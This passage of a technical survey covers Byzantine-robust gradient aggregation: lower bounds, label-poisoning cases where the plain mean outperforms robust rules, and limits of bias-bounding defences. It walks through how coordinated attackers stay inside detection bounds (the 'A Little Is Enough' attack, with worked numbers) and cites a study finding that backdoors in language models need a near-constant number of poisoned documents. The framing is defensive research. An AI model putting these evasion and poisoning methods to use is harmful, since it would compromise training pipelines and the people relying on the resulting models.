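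*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses this ambiguity to prove a lower bound. It constructs two training problems with different solutions for which a valid robust aggregator returns the same output at every step, so any method that relies on that output must fail on at least one of them. Under the limit Allouah and colleagues state in *Fixing by Mixing*, the squared gradient cannot in general fall below order (f/n)·G², however long training runs.

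The floor rises further if the differences between clients also grow with the length of the honest gradient. Ruan and colleagues allow the variance between clients to be as large as G² + B²‖∇f‖² and obtain a floor of order κG²/(1 − κB²). The guarantee disappears as κB² approaches 1, so a server with very different clients needs an accurate aggregator, with a small κ, to guarantee any progress.

Small differences between clients' data can also matter. Zhao and colleagues analyse a rule that behaves like the mean for nearby vectors and like the geometric median for distant ones. Slight differences between clients add a term of order ε·σ_μ·d to its error bound, up to a logarithmic factor, where σ_μ measures how much the clients' data differ. This term grows faster with d than the other terms, which grow as √d.

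### When the plain mean does better

Robust rules guard against arbitrary vectors, which has a drawback when the attacker is weaker. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study malicious clients that can falsify their data labels but otherwise follow the protocol.

Let A be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average. If a fraction ε of the clients is poisoned, the bias of the plain mean is at most εA, which gives a floor of order ε²A². The corresponding floors for robust rules depend on ξ, the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. A is unbounded under arbitrary attacks but bounded when the poisoning consists of wrong labels. For softmax regression, a simple classifier, Peng and colleagues prove a bound on A that depends only on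 the number of classes and the size of the inputs.

When clients' data differ greatly, A and ξ are of similar size. The floor is then of order ε²ξ² for the plain mean and ε²ξ²/(1 − 2ε)² for the trimmed mean. The difference is small at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 the trimmed mean's floor is 25 times as high, ignoring constants. No method that ignores clients' identities can achieve a floor below order ε²ξ² in this setting.

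The experiments used ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each client held a single class of images, the plain mean was the most accurate rule on MNIST and CIFAR10, though it was less accurate than training without an attack. When every client had a random share of the data, the robust rules usually matched or beat the plain mean, which was clearly the worst rule in softmax regression. The experiments measured overall accuracy, so they don't show whether a backdoor would succeed.

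The finding is a reason to match the defence to what the attacker can do, since the plain mean still has no bound against arbitrary vectors. When attackers can only poison data, other defences become possible. In *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, Yu and Fang (2026) have clients cooperate to detect which of them have poisoned data. If all clients draw from the same distribution, the loss due to the attack approaches order 1/√m as the number of clients grows, where m is the number of examples per client. This matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

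Yi and colleagues show that the server cannot always make the choice from the vectors alone. They describe two kinds of attack that call for opposite responses but that the server cannot tell apart, so no single rule is sure to improve on the plain mean. Their server prepares two candidate models, one for each case, and the clients vote between them after measuring each model's loss on fresh samples of their data.

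### Attacks that stay inside the bound

*A Little Is Enough*, a 2019 paper by Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, showed that attackers don't need to send outliers. In its attack, malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of each gradient entry, then all send the mean shifted by a small fraction of a standard deviation. HIDRA applies the same principle to blocks instead of single entries.

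The growth of σ with dimension also helps such attacks against whole-vector filters. Suppose 90 honest clients send gradients with a million independent entries of variance 1, and ten malicious clients send the honest mean shifted by 0.3 in every entry. The malicious vectors lie 300 from the honest mean, closer than the honest ones, which are about 1,000 away. The attack adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 300², or 8,100, to the variance along the direction of the shift. The honest vectors alone produce a top variance of about 10,000, so the filter would examine a different direction. With 10,000 clients and the same malicious share, the top variance without the attack would be only about 121, and the filter would detect the attack immediately.

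The undetected attack shifts the average by 30 per step, which is small compared with the honest mean's sampling error of about 105. But if the shift keeps the same direction and the honest gradient does not counteract it, the accumulated bias overtakes the accumulated noise after about 12 steps and is nine times as large after 1,000. Momentum helps because it reduces the noise that hides the shift. In Ruan and colleagues' tests against *A Little Is Enough*, momentum improved the results of every aggregator but did not close the gap to honest training.

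Backdoors raise a different problem, because they may need very few poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant, so the share of the data that had to be poisoned fell about 43-fold from the smallest dataset to the largest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

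At such low poisoning rates, most batches contain no poisoned examples, and a batch that does may contain only one. If one of 1,000 gradients is poisoned, it must lie roughly 90σ from the honest mean to trigger a filter with a threshold of 9σ², although no honest gradient can lie further than 32σ away. A poisoned gradient at 32σ would shift the average by only 0.03σ, well within any bound in this literature. A bias bound limits how far each poisoned batch can move the model, but a small shift may be enough to implant a backdoor.

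### Bias-bounding as one layer of defence

Lee and colleagues treat attacks that stay within the bias bound as outside RandEigen's scope. They write that bounding the bias is not a complete defence against poisoning, and they leave a systematic study of low-bias attacks to future work.

The argument for robust aggregation is that few other general defences exist. A robust aggregator needs no knowledge of the trigger, the target class or the attacker's aim. It fits into SGD wherever the program averages gradients, in a data centre or in federated learning, and can be adapted to other optimisers such as Adam. It also prevents the simplest and most destructive attack, in which one client takes control of the model by sending a huge vector. The remaining attacks have to be gradual, coordinated or very specific.

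The protection introduces error even when nobody attacks. Ruan and colleagues cite a proof that any rule tolerating f corrupt vectors out of n must, on some entirely honest inputs, miss the mean by a squared distance of at least f/(n − f) times the total variance. For f = 10 and n = 100, that is about 11 per cent of the variance. A defender who sets f high to be safe accepts more of this error at every step.

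Other defences rely on signs of poisoning that a bias bound does not account for. Peng and colleagues mention methods that remove suspicious examples before training, and others that prune the parts of a trained network that stay inactive on clean data, because those parts may contain a backdoor. Neither approach depends on how far a poisoned gradient lies from the rest, so a defender can combine them with a robust aggregator.
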